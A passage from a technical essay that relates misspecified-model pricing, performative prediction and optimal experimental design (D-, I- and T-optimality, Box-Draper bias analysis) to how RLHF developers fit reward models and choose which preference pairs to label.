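| 1 | 3.25 | 87% |
| 2 | 2.63 | 96% |
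| 3 | 2.31 | 99% |

Even after the price reaches 2, the line still describes demand poorly overall. It predicts no demand at a price of 4, where true demand is 0.14, and demand of 0.74 for a free product, where true demand is 1. These errors do no harm because the seller uses the line only to decide which way to move from 2, where its height and slope are both correct.

### The conditions

The price settles only if the steps do not overshoot too far. Differentiating the formula for the next price shows that a small error in the current price is multiplied, after one refit, by D·D″/(2D′²). Besbes and Zeevi therefore require that

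½ · D(p)·|D″(p)| / D′(p)² < 1 at every allowed price

The left side is 0 for a straight line and ½ for an exponential curve. Logit demand is an S-shaped curve on which nearly everyone buys at low prices and hardly anyone does at high ones. It meets the condition as long as fewer than three quarters of customers buy.

When almost everyone buys, a small price change makes little difference to sales, so the fitted line is nearly flat. With D(p) = 1/(1 + e^(p − 4.1)) and a price of 1, 96% of customers buy and the seller's next price is 12.1, far above the best price of about 3.3. Later refits bring this price back down. The condition guarantees that prices converge, but some sellers' prices will converge without it.

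The estimate must also overcome noise in sales. If each period's sales have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated slope has a standard error of σ·√(2/n)/δ, so smaller price changes need many more measurements, as in evolutionary operation. But with a larger gap between the prices, the line's slope is an average over a wider stretch of the curve, and that average differs from the slope at p.

Besbes and Zeevi's first theorem balances the two by requiring δ to shrink to zero from batch to batch, but slowly enough that δ√n/log n grows without limit. The price then converges to the true optimum from any starting point, provided that the shape condition holds and each refit uses only the latest batch of sales. The theorem also assumes that demand is smooth and falls as the price rises, that a single price within the allowed range maximises revenue, and that extreme noise is very rare.

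Their second theorem concerns the revenue lost along the way. If each batch is longer than the last by a constant factor and δ = n^(−1/4), the total expected loss over T periods, compared with a seller who knew the demand curve from the start, is at most

C · (log T)² · √T

for some constant C. The average loss per period therefore shrinks towards zero. Even a seller who knows that demand is a straight line, and has only to learn its two coefficients, cannot guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than √T. So in the long run, having the wrong model costs this seller very little.

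The theorem guarantees little over short runs. If C were 1 and the best possible revenue were 1 per period, the bound would not rule out the seller earning nothing until about period 5,500.

### What the simulations add

Besbes and Zeevi also simulated shorter runs, with 500 randomly drawn demand curves of each type. The seller refitted the line to all past data. The gap between prices at time t was ρ·t^(−1/4), so a larger ρ meant more experimentation. Besbes and Zeevi measured revenue as a share of what a seller who knew the curve would have earned.

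With a noise level of 0.5 and 1,000 periods, raising ρ from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the share from 91% to 87% when demand was a straight line and raised it from 80% to 96% when demand was logit. The 96% is doubtful because five of the six figures for wrong models at this setting in Besbes and Zeevi's 2014 draft are identical to those for half as much noise, which looks like a copying error. Raising ρ only to 0.5 gave 87% for logit demand and left the straight-line case at 91%. At the lower noise level, the same increase from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the share from 95% to 91% for straight-line demand and raised it from 92% to 96% for logit demand.

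Larger perturbations therefore seem to protect against a wrong model, though they reduce revenue slightly when the model is right. The evidence is only suggestive, because the logit and straight-line curves also differed in their best prices and in how steeply demand fell.

Using all past data can also lead to worse prices. Besbes and Zeevi ran the exponential example 1,000 times, for 10,000 periods each. When the seller kept only recent sales, the final prices clustered around the optimum of 2, whatever the starting price. When the seller kept everything and started at 4.5, they clustered around 2.75, which earns about 5% less. The exponential curve is flatter at high prices, and in a least-squares fit the points furthest from the average price affect the slope most, so a few early sales at high prices kept the fitted line too flat. But the final prices varied much less from run to run when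 the seller kept all the data. Reward-model developers face a similar choice about whether to keep old preference labels.

### A model with too few parameters

The seller's line has two coefficients, and Besbes and Zeevi show that both are necessary. Suppose the seller is sure that everyone would take the product if it were free, fixes a at 1 and estimates only b. One price per round is now enough to fit the line, since it has to pass through demand of 1 at a price of 0. This gives

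b = (1 − D(p))/p

next price = 1/(2b) = p/(2·(1 − D(p)))

The price stops changing only when D(p) = ½. The seller ends up at the price at which half the customers buy, whether or not that is the best price.

For D(p) = 1/(1 + e^(p − 3)), the seller settles at 3 although the best price is about 2.6. At 3, the fitted line falls by 0.17 for each unit of price, while true demand falls by 0.25. The seller therefore underestimates how many customers a higher price drives away, and further refitting never corrects this. The line matches the observed sales perfectly, so the seller sees no sign of misfit. The loss here is only about 4% of revenue, but the method doesn't guarantee a small loss for other demand curves.

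The price may also never settle. Near its resting point, each refit multiplies the gap between the price and that point by 1 − E, where E is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1%. In the example above, E is 1.5, so the price overshoots each time by half the previous gap and converges. With D(p) = 1/(1 + e^(p − 4.1)), E is 2.05 at the resting point and the overshoots grow. A seller who starts at the best price, about 3.3, moves to 5.4 and then back to 3.4. The price eventually alternates between about 3.6 and 4.7, and average revenue is about 15% below the best possible. Besbes and Zeevi point out that such a seller might conclude that the market keeps changing, although the demand curve is constant. If the seller instead fits both coefficients and tries two nearby prices per round, the price converges to the best price for this same curve.

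### Random price shocks

Comparing sales at two nearby prices works only if nothing else changes between them. A fashion retailer sells different items from week to week and sets each price according to the item's colour, style and season. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, study a seller in this position. True demand is

demand = f(x) − b·p + noise

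where x describes the item and f may be any bounded function. The seller assumes that f is a straight line, a + c·x.

The misfit in f now distorts the estimate of b. Suppose the straight line underestimates demand for some items, and the seller's pricing rule happens to give those items high prices. Sales at high prices will then be better than the line predicts, and the regression will underestimate how much customers mind the price. Collecting more data in the same way makes the seller more confident of the wrong b.

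Nambiar and colleagues' remedy is to add a random shock u to every price. A coin flip decides whether u is +δ or −δ, and δ shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4). The seller then estimates b from the shocks alone:

estimate of b = −Σ(u·demand) / Σu²

The coin flip is independent of the item, the noise and the seller's best guess of the price, so all three average out of the first sum and only −b·u² remains. The estimate of b is therefore correct on average, no matter how wrong the model of f is. The seller then uses this estimate to fit a and c by ordinary regression.

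In one simulation, where the true b was 0.9 and f was strongly curved, Nambiar and colleagues obtained an average estimate of 0.90 from the shocks. A simulated seller who added the same kind of random shocks but ran an ordinary regression on the full price got 0.50, the lowest value the simulation allowed. The regression mixed the random variation with the much larger variation in prices that came from the pricing rule. When f was nearly straight, the seller using ordinary regression got 0.86 and earned more revenue than one using the shock-based method, which uses the data less efficiently when there is little misfit.

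Nambiar and colleagues also tested the method using three years of sales records from a chain of department stores. A demand model fitted to those records stood in for real shoppers, much as a gold reward model stands in for human judges. The method earned 8–20% more revenue than methods that ignored the problem, but this result depends on how realistic the demand model was.

Even with random shocks, the seller does not find the best possible price for each item. Nambiar and colleagues prove that the loss grows only as √T compared with the best *linear* pricing rule. Compared with a seller who knows f, the loss grows in proportion to T, because no linear rule can follow a curved f. Besbes and Zeevi's seller avoids this limit because there is only one price to find, and a line can match a curve's height and slope at a single point.

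Exploring only at the start is not enough either. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies competing sellers who first set prices at random and then repeatedly fit a demand line that leaves out their rivals' prices. After the random phase, their prices tend to rise and fall together. A seller who raises the price as rivals raise theirs loses few customers, so the fitted line underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. If the sellers began with similar prices, all above or all below the competitive level, prices end up above that level and can reach what a monopolist would charge. The sellers profit from the error here, at their customers' expense, but each still has the wrong slope. According to work the paper cites, sellers who keep adding independent random changes to their prices converge to the competitive price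 instead.

### Stable points and optima

The literature on *performative prediction*, which studies models whose use changes the data they are later applied to, has general terms for describing these failures. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a model *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data its own use produces leaves it unchanged. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that stable models are close to optimal under some conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available, even though the loss function is strongly convex, which normally makes optimisation easy. In some of these cases, repeated refitting reliably converges to that worst model. The airline that protects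 no seats and the one-parameter seller who charges 3 have both reached stable points. Similarly, in RLHF, the policy may still give poor answers even when it and the reward model have stopped changing from round to round.

### From prices to answers

The pricing results suggest that a reward model can be wrong about most possible answers and still improve the policy. It needs to predict correctly which small changes to the current policy's answers would make them better, and developers need to refit it before the policy has changed much. On-policy data provide this local information as long as the policy's answers keep varying, as the seller's prices do because of δ.

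The one-parameter seller shows that the reward model must also be flexible enough to learn the local slope. Reward models have millions or billions of parameters, but they can still get the slope wrong in particular directions. For example, when people improved summaries by shortening them in Stiennon and colleagues' work, the reward model too rarely scored the shorter version higher. Developers can look for such errors by making small, controlled edits to answers and checking whether the reward model's scores change in the same direction as human preferences.

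Developers have one advantage over Nambiar and colleagues' retailer, who sees each item's sales at only one price at a time. A labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, and only the difference between their scores matters, so misfit does damage only when it varies between answers to the same prompt. For example, if the policy's longer answers also tend to be more accurate, a reward model may attribute to length a preference that is due to accuracy. To mimic random price shocks, developers could lengthen or shorten answers at random without changing their content, and estimate the effect of length from those edits. That is much harder to do cleanly with text than with a price.

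The seller's problem is also much simpler, because a price can only go up or down, and two nearby prices are enough to measure the only slope. An answer can change in countless ways, and sampling from the policy measures only those in which its answers differ. If the policy includes a table in every answer to a certain kind of question, comparing these answers can't show whether the table helps. The way the reward model scores tables then goes untested in every later round, like the airline's belief about the seats it no longer protects.

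Besbes and Zeevi's theorems also assume a single best price and a demand curve without sharp bends. Nobody knows whether human preferences over answers have a shape this simple, and the KL penalty does not keep each step within the region where the local slope holds. The seller also knows that revenue is price times sales and observes sales directly, so the seller is uncertain only about the demand curve. Labels, by contrast, may measure the wrong thing, as they did when labellers rewarded copied sentences. A policy that follows the correct slope of the labellers' preferences will then still move in the wrong direction.

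## Fitting a straight line to a curve: efficient designs and safe designs

The seller in the pricing example could safely fit a straight line to curved demand because the two prices in each round were close together and the seller kept moving them. Experimenters often want more from a fitted line, such as predictions over a whole range of settings from a single batch of runs. Making all the runs at the two ends of the range is best if the true relationship is a straight line, but if it curves even slightly, that becomes a worse choice as the number of runs grows.

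### D-optimality and the equivalence theorem

Suppose the average response at setting x is θ₁f₁(x) + … + θ_k f_k(x), where the experimenter knows the functions f and wants to estimate the k coefficients θ. For a straight line, k = 2, f₁(x) = 1 and f₂(x) = x. Each run has independent noise with variance σ². If a design ξ puts a share wᵢ of its n runs at xᵢ, its *information matrix* is

M(ξ) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ

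and the least-squares estimates have covariance matrix (σ²/n)·M(ξ)⁻¹. Their joint confidence region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det M(ξ). A *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant and so makes this region as small as possible.

An experimenter may care more about predictions than about coefficients. The variance of the predicted response at x is (σ²/n)·d(x; ξ), where

d(x; ξ) = f(x)ᵀ M(ξ)⁻¹ f(x)

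Atkinson, in *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, credits Kirstine Smith with working out, in 1918, the designs that minimise the largest prediction variance for polynomials up to the sixth degree. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that this aim and D-optimality lead to the same designs. Their theorem says that if any one of these statements about a design ξ is true, all of them are:

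1. ξ maximises det M(ξ).
2. ξ minimises the largest value of d(x; ξ) over all allowed x.
3. The largest value of d(x; ξ) is exactly k.

The third statement makes it easy to check a proposed design. The average of d over a design's own runs is always k, so its maximum is at least k. If the experimenter moves a small share of the runs to a new point x, log det M(ξ) initially changes at the rate d(x; ξ) − k. Moving a small share of the runs to any point where d exceeds k therefore improves the design, and if there is no such point, no change can improve it.

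This also gives a way to build a design step by step, by making each new run where the prediction is most uncertain. As in ridge analysis, the calculated uncertainty includes noise but not misfit.

The theorem treats the shares wᵢ as continuous, but real experiments have whole numbers of runs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed that rounding makes a design worse by a factor of only about 1 + 1/n. Rounding can still matter in very small experiments. Atkinson notes that with four runs and a quadratic curve, the D-optimal design repeats one of three points, while the design with the smallest maximum variance uses four different points.

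### Two points for two coefficients

If we code the range of interest to run from −1 to 1 and centre the design on 0, M(ξ) for a straight line is diagonal with entries 1 and m, where m is the mean squared position of the runs. Its determinant is m, which is largest when half the runs are at each end. For that design, d(x; ξ) = 1 + x², which reaches its maximum of 2 at the ends. The third condition therefore holds, and no other design has a larger determinant.

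The fitted line then passes exactly through the average response at each end. Repeated runs still let us estimate pure error, but two settings and two coefficients leave 2 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom for lack of fit, so the F test has nothing to compare with the pure error.

Suppose the true response includes an extra term bx². This term raises the response by b at both ends and leaves it unchanged at the centre, so the fitted line is on average too high by b at the centre. The systematic error is greatest there, but the calculated standard error is lowest because d is smallest. With σ = 1, b = 0.25 and 600 runs, the line is wrong at the centre by about six standard errors.

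### Box and Draper's calculation

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, assumed that the fitted model is always wrong to some extent. They judged a design by the model's average squared error over the region of interest, which is partly due to noise and partly due to bias.

For a line fitted with a symmetric design, the slope is correct on average and the intercept is too high by bm. The systematic error at x is therefore b(m − x²). Averaging over the range from −1 to 1 gives

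average variance = (σ²/n)·(1 + 1/(3m))

average squared bias = b²·(m² − 2m/3 + 1/5)

The bias is smallest at m = 1/3, which is also the mean squared position of points spread evenly over the range. A design with this m has an average variance of 2σ²/n and an average squared bias of 4b²/45. The end-point design has a lower variance, 4σ²/(3n), but a squared bias of 8b²/15, six times as large. Equating the two totals shows that the spread-out design wins when

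b² > 1.5·σ²/n

The right side shrinks as n grows. With σ = 1 and b = 0.25, the designs tie at 24 runs:

| Runs | Average squared error, runs at the ends | Average squared error, spread-out runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.256 | 0.339 |
| 24 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 96 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| 600 | 0.036 | 0.009 |

Going from 96 to 600 runs hardly helps the end-point design, because nearly all of its remaining error is bias. Guarding against misfit therefore matters more as the data grows, so a developer with 100,000 preference labels has more reason to worry about it than one with 1,000.

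Box and Draper also looked for the best m when runs can fall outside the range of interest. They described each design by its root-mean-square position, √m. The best √m is 0.58 if bias is the only source of error, 0.62 if variance and bias contribute equally, and 0.72 if variance contributes four times as much as bias. If there is no curvature, it is best to spread the runs as widely as possible. Box and Draper considered equal contributions typical and concluded that an experimenter who had to ignore either variance or bias might do better to ignore variance.

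That conclusion depends on how much curvature is typical, and they admitted that their idea of a typical case was not very precise. In the equal case, b is about 4.5 times σ/√n. A test on a design with some runs in the middle would detect curvature that large more than half the time, and the experimenter could then fit a curve instead. The advice reverses when the curvature is so slight that b is smaller than half of σ/√n, because the end-point design then has the lowest average error of any symmetric design confined to the range.

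Box and Draper's more general result holds for polynomials of any degree and any number of factors. If the true function is a polynomial of higher degree than the fitted one, the average squared bias is smallest when the design's moments (the averages of powers and products of the settings) match those of an even spread over the region of interest. Roughly, experimenters should measure where they will use the predictions, and in the same proportions. For a reward model, this means measuring on the answers the policy will give during the next optimisation, not only the ones it gives now.

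### The dispute over optimality criteria

In 1959, the year of Box and Draper's paper, Jack Kiefer presented a general theory of optimal design to the Royal Statistical Society. According to Atkinson, Box did not comment on the paper, and Kiefer complained in his reply to the discussion that many of the comments came from "a careless reading of my paper". In *After 50+ Years in Statistics, An Exchange*, Sacks and Ylvisaker (2012) recall tension between theorists and practitioners in that period. Sacks, a former student of Kiefer's, joked that their department's name, Mathematical Statistics, suggested that "data enter at their peril".

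For Kiefer's school, choosing a design is a mathematical problem. The experimenter states a model, a region and a criterion, then uses the theory to find the best design and measure how far any other falls short. In Atkinson's example with two factors and a second-order equation, the traditional three-by-three grid has a D-efficiency of 97.4%, so the best possible design would need only 2.6% fewer runs to estimate the coefficients equally well.

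The theory helps more when the region has an awkward shape. In another of Atkinson's examples, some combinations of two factors are impossible, which leaves 20 candidate settings. The D-optimal design for 20 runs uses only eight of these settings. Atkinson doubts that anyone could find a good design for such a region without an algorithm.

Kiefer's *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* extended the theorem to many other criteria, including some for fitting response surfaces and for extrapolation. He later encouraged statisticians to compare designs under several criteria.

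Box objected that the theory requires information experimenters don't have. He wrote that if a statistician asked for the important variables, the exact region and the form of the relationship, most investigators would answer, "I don't know these things but I hope to find them out". He called the theory's designs "alphabetically optimal", after the letters that name the criteria. He thought the whole investigation should be optimised, and that making each experiment optimal on its own would not achieve that.

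Box also thought that regular patterns made it easier to decide what to do next. An experiment with three factors at two levels each has eight runs, which form the corners of a cube. Each of the cube's 12 edges joins two runs that differ in only one factor, so an unexpected result at one corner or along one edge stands out. He complained that optimal designs usually scatter their points irregularly and offer little such guidance.

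*Practical Aspects for Designing Statistically Optimal Experiments*, a guide for practitioners, raises a similar concern. It compares a D-optimal design with an I-optimal one, which minimises the average prediction variance, and finds that neither allows a lack-of-fit test. Some optimal designs do allow one. Atkinson's has eight settings for six coefficients, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the test, but only by luck, since the criterion doesn't take them into account.

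Box and Draper were also calculating an optimal design, using a criterion and an assumed true function. So the disagreement was more about what to assume than about whether to use mathematics. For data collected in rounds, Box's position is stronger, because the labels in one round also determine which mistakes the developer can discover before the next. But a developer who rejects formal criteria altogether cannot calculate how much precision they give up for a given exploration budget.

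### Designs that keep some runs in the middle

For a straight line, this loss is easy to calculate. Suppose an experimenter splits a share w of the runs equally between the two ends and makes the rest at the centre, so that m = w. If the true response includes a term bx², that term adds w(1 − w)·nb² on average to the lack-of-fit sum of squares. The curvature signal in the table is w(1 − w).

| Share of runs at −1, 0 and 1 | Average variance (× σ²/n) | Average squared bias (× b²) | Curvature signal | D-efficiency |
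|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.533 | 0 | 100% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.50 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 82% |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.67 | 0.117 | 0.250 | 71% |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 0.222 | 58% |

Moving a third of the runs from the ends to the centre raises the average variance by an eighth, cuts the squared bias by more than 60%, and makes a lack-of-fit test possible. The resulting design has a lower average squared error than the end-point design when b² exceeds 0.5·σ²/n. The design in the bottom row has the lowest bias but needs 73% more runs than the end-point design to estimate the two coefficients as precisely.

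Runs can be spread out without making curvature detectable. A design with half its runs at −0.58 and half at 0.58 would have the same average variance and bias as the bottom row, but a curvature signal of zero. Box and Draper therefore made detectability a second requirement. Among designs with the right spread, they recommended one with a fairly large fourth moment, meaning that some runs are far from the centre and others close to it.

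Even a good test can miss curvature large enough to matter. With σ = 1, b = 0.25 and 96 runs, the average squared error of the end-point design is 1.8 times that of the design in the bottom row. If the noise level is known, a test at the 5% level on the bottom-row design would detect the curvature only 21% of the time with 96 runs, and 82% of the time with 600. A non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to move all the runs back to the ends.

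With several factors, centre points can miss curvature. Box and Draper show that the difference between the corner and centre averages depends only on the sum of the coefficients of the squared terms. If the surface bends upwards in one factor and equally downwards in another, the effects cancel. Box and Liu found a saddle-shaped surface of this general kind in their paper helicopter experiment.

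In 1975, Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed a more direct approach to detection, called *T-optimality*, for an experimenter who has two rival models and wants to know which is right. The experimenter assumes that one model is true, fits the other to it as closely as possible, and chooses the runs that make the remaining difference largest. If the rivals are a line and a quadratic, this means maximising w(1 − w), so half the runs go to the centre and a quarter to each end.

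That design is the best one for detecting a quadratic term, but it cannot detect every departure from a line. The curve x³ − x is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so adding any multiple of it to the true curve would not change the average result at any of those points. An experimenter who suspects such a curve needs runs at other points. No finite design can reveal every misfit, so experimenters have to decide which kinds to look for.

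William DuMouchel and Bradley Jones proposed a less demanding way to express such suspicions in 1994, in a paper that SAS cites in the manual for its design software. The experimenter divides the model's terms into *primary* terms, which the model certainly needs, and *potential* terms, which it might need. Each potential coefficient gets a prior distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τσ. The design then maximises

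det(XᵀX + K/τ²)

where X has a row for each run and a column for every term of either kind, and K is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each potential term and 0 for each primary one. The prior makes up for missing information about the potential terms, so the experiment can have fewer runs than the total number of terms.

With a line as the primary model and bx² as the potential term, maximising the determinant means maximising w·[w(1 − w) + 1/(nτ²)]. The best share of runs at the centre is zero if nτ² is 1 or less, 23% if it is 4 and 30% if it is 16, approaching a third as nτ² grows. For a fixed degree of suspicion of curvature, a larger experiment should therefore put a larger share of its runs at the centre, the same pattern as in Box and Draper's calculation.

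A third compromise is to limit the bias. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025), which credits Box and Draper with largely starting the theory of robust design, looks for the design with the lowest variance among those whose worst-case bias stays below a chosen bound. It also shows that any *minimax* design, one that minimises the worst-case total error, solves this problem for some value of the bound. The experimenter still has to choose that value, and data from a design without middle runs cannot help with the choice.

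### When only differences matter

Box and Draper's calculation measures error in the predicted level of the response. They listed the case where only changes in the response between points matter as unfinished work. Preference labels fall into this case, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores.

The systematic error of the line at x is b(m − x²). The term bm cancels in the predicted difference between two points, so the bias in that difference is the same for every symmetric design. The variance of the slope, σ²/(nm), is still lowest when all the runs are at the ends. The end-point design is therefore always better on average for predicting differences when the truth is quadratic, however large the experiment. Its disadvantage in the earlier calculation came entirely from error in the overall level.

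If the true curve includes gx³ instead of bx², the misfit biases the estimated slope. The estimate is too high by g with the end-point design and by 0.6g with evenly spread runs. Averaged over all pairs of points in the range, even spreading predicts differences better once g² exceeds 12.5·σ²/n. More data still favours spreading, but the misfit has to be much larger before spreading is the better choice.

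For a reward model, this weakens one argument for spreading labels out, but not the argument that doing so helps detect a wrong model. Suppose b is negative and the best setting lies inside the range. A fitted line is still highest at one of the ends, whichever design produced the data. Runs in the middle don't make choosing a setting from the line any more accurate, but they can show the experimenter that a line is the wrong model.

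Developers who select preference queries by optimal design take on the same risk. For example, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Its guarantees depend on both assumptions, and queries chosen to estimate the weights precisely may not reveal a missing feature.

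## Choosing which pairs of answers to label

Generating an answer costs much less than having a person judge it. A developer can therefore generate far more answers than anyone will label and use optimal design to choose which pairs labellers see.

### The information in one label

Suppose an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. The features are usually the numbers that a language model computes just before its output layer. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 of them, according to Liu and colleagues' survey. Let z be the difference between two answers' features, and p the Bradley-Terry probability that labellers prefer the first answer. One label on the pair then adds

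p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

to the information matrix.

As with the straight line, the zzᵀ part means that a developer learns more from comparing answers with very different features. The new factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of a label counted as 0 or 1, and it is largest when labellers are evenly split. It equals 0.25 for a tie, 0.20 for a score gap of 1 and 0.045 for a gap of 3. For the same feature difference, a developer needs 5.5 labels at a gap of 3 to learn as much as from one label at a tie.

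These two factors work against each other, because answers with very different features often have very different scores. With a single feature of weight 1, a label is most informative when the feature differs by 2.4, and labellers then prefer the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time. If the weight is 2, the best difference is 1.2. So the best design depends on the weights that the labels are meant to estimate, a problem that doesn't arise when fitting a straight line by least squares. Developers can deal with this by working in stages. They label a varied first batch, fit the model, use it to estimate p for the remaining pairs, choose the next batch and refit.

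### Three candidate pairs

Suppose a prompt has four answers: a plain one, a detailed one, a friendly one, and one that is both detailed and friendly. The two features, detail and friendliness, are each 0 or 1. The developer can compare each of the other three answers with the plain one, so the feature differences are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The D-optimal shares of the labels depend on the true weights:

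| Weights (detail, friendliness) | Detailed vs plain | Friendly vs plain | Combined vs plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2, 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2, −2 | 28% | 28% | 44% |

With weights of 2 and 1, the combined answer scores 3 more than the plain one. Labellers nearly always choose it, so the developer learns little from this comparison. If the weights are instead 2 and −2, the features cancel and labellers split evenly, which makes this pair the most informative.

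Equal shares are a fairly safe start. Their D-efficiency is 86% if the weights are 2 and 1, and 98% if they are 2 and −2. If a developer guesses 2 and 1 and commits to the design for those weights, but the true weights are 2 and −2, the D-efficiency is only 61%.

### A design aimed at the final policy

D-optimality favours pairs that give precise joint estimates of all the weights, although some weights may hardly affect the policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) instead chooses pairs by how much their labels should improve the final policy. The paper considers a developer who uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats λ·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as an answer's score and fits it with the Bradley-Terry formula.

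The developer generates a pool of answers to each prompt from the starting policy. A design assigns a probability to each pair of answers to the same prompt. The developer draws n pairs according to these probabilities, sends them to labellers and then trains the policy. Han and colleagues judge a policy by its average true reward minus λ times its KL divergence, and ask how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

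Let θ* be the best policy's parameters and θ̂ the estimates. Near the best policy, the shortfall is, up to constant factors,

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ*)

In the linear case, I is the covariance matrix of the features across the best policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in a feature's weight is therefore harmless if, for every prompt, all the answers the policy might give have the same value of that feature.

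The estimates have a covariance of roughly Σ_D⁻¹/n, where Σ_D is the average of λ²zzᵀ over the design D. Putting the two together, the expected shortfall is roughly

tr(I·Σ_D⁻¹)/n

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The best design minimises this trace. It is a form of I-optimality, with the prediction variance averaged over the answers that the policy will give.

In the example with four answers, suppose that detail and friendliness are uncorrelated across the policy's answers and that detail has four times the variance of friendliness. If only the detailed and friendly pairs were available, the trace criterion would give the detailed pair two thirds of the labels, while D-optimality would split the labels evenly.

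Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, DPO's shortfall is very likely to be at most a constant times tr(I·Σ_D⁻¹)/n. They also prove that no method of estimating the policy from the same design can have an average shortfall below a smaller constant times the same quantity. So a better training algorithm can reduce the shortfall from badly chosen pairs by at most a constant factor. That factor may be large, partly because the constants have to account for p(1 − p), which Σ_D leaves out. Han and colleagues can leave it out because they assume that scores are bounded, which keeps p(1 − p) away from zero.

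The trace also depends on the unknown θ*. Han and colleagues calculate the design from the starting policy's parameters instead of working in stages. They prove this raises the trace by at most a constant factor, which depends on how far the best policy is from the starting policy. A strong KL penalty keeps that distance small. In later rounds, a developer could recalculate the design from the current policy, but the bounds assume that all pairs come from one design fixed in advance.

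### Tests on film reviews and dialogue

Han and colleagues first simulated cases in which their assumptions hold exactly. Designs calculated from the starting policy did nearly as well as those calculated from the true parameters, and better than choosing pairs uniformly. The worst method drew both answers from the starting policy, as RLHF developers commonly do. The simulated starting policies put most of their probability on a few answers, so this method mostly compared those few with one another.

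In the next test, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward. In one version, they picked 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers. In the other, they used a fixed set of 175 prompts and picked one of the 28 pairs among eight answers to each. In both versions, the policy achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than one trained on the first 175 prompts or the first two answers, respectively. They repeated the first version 30 times and the second 80 times with newly generated answers.

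The largest test used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset of dialogues, which people had already labelled. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the pairs and trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on them. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the answers that labellers had preferred. For both percentages and at three levels of randomness in sampling, training on the selected pairs gave a higher win rate than training on the same number of pairs from the start of the dataset.

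This evidence is weaker than the IMDb results. A win rate over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the three sampling levels test the same trained policies. The first half of a dataset is not a random half, so some of the gain could come from the order of the pairs. Because the dataset has just one pair per example, only the IMDb experiment with eight answers tested the main idea of generating many answers and labelling few.

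### Rankings, regret and labellers

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) aim to rank the answers to every question correctly. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single points to lists of answers, showing that a D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction error on any list. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset, their design needed 300 labels to rank the answers as well as the closest alternatives did with 1,000. But they generated these labels from a linear model fitted to the real ones, which ruled out model misfit.

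Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, minimise *regret*, which is how far the answer the reward model scores highest falls short of the best available one, on the prompt where the shortfall is greatest. With d features and T labels, their design's regret is at most of order d/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in the worst case.

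The proof requires at least d² labels, where d is the number of features, or about 16.8 million labels for LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features. Han and colleagues compressed the features to 128 before calculating their design for the dialogues, which would lower the requirement to 16,384. Even with 128 features, the upper bound on average regret with 100,000 labels is about 35, although regret cannot exceed 2 in the units Scheid and colleagues use. Their result is therefore useful for judging how fast regret shrinks, but not how large it is.

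Scheid and colleagues also prove that if an adversary changes the available answers at every step, no selection rule can guarantee that regret shrinks to zero. A policy in training also changes the pool of answers every round, though not adversarially, so guarantees for a fixed pool do not necessarily apply.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the labeller as well as the pair. Each labeller has a reliability β for each subject, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, so each label adds β²p(1 − p)·zzᵀ to the information matrix. The most reliable labeller is not always the most informative. If two answers' scores differ by 3, a labeller with β = 1 provides 4.6 times as much information as one with β = 2, because the second labeller would choose the higher-scoring answer 99.8% of the time.

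Liu and colleagues' method works in stages. At each stage, it refits the model and then chooses the pair and labeller that most increase the determinant. They criticise the designs of Mukherjee and colleagues and of Scheid and colleagues for leaving out p(1 − p), which may make those designs suboptimal. The same objection applies to Han and colleagues' Σ_D.

### Labelling near-ties

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that D-optimality and G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance, are poorly suited to preference data. Both depend only on the widths of the confidence intervals for score gaps, but a developer needs only the sign of the gap to predict which answer people prefer. Suppose one pair's interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and another's from −0.2 to 0.4. A rule based on width selects the first pair, although the sign of its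 gap is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from half the interval's width and selects the pair with the largest result. Here the results are −0.5 and 0.2, so it selects the second pair.

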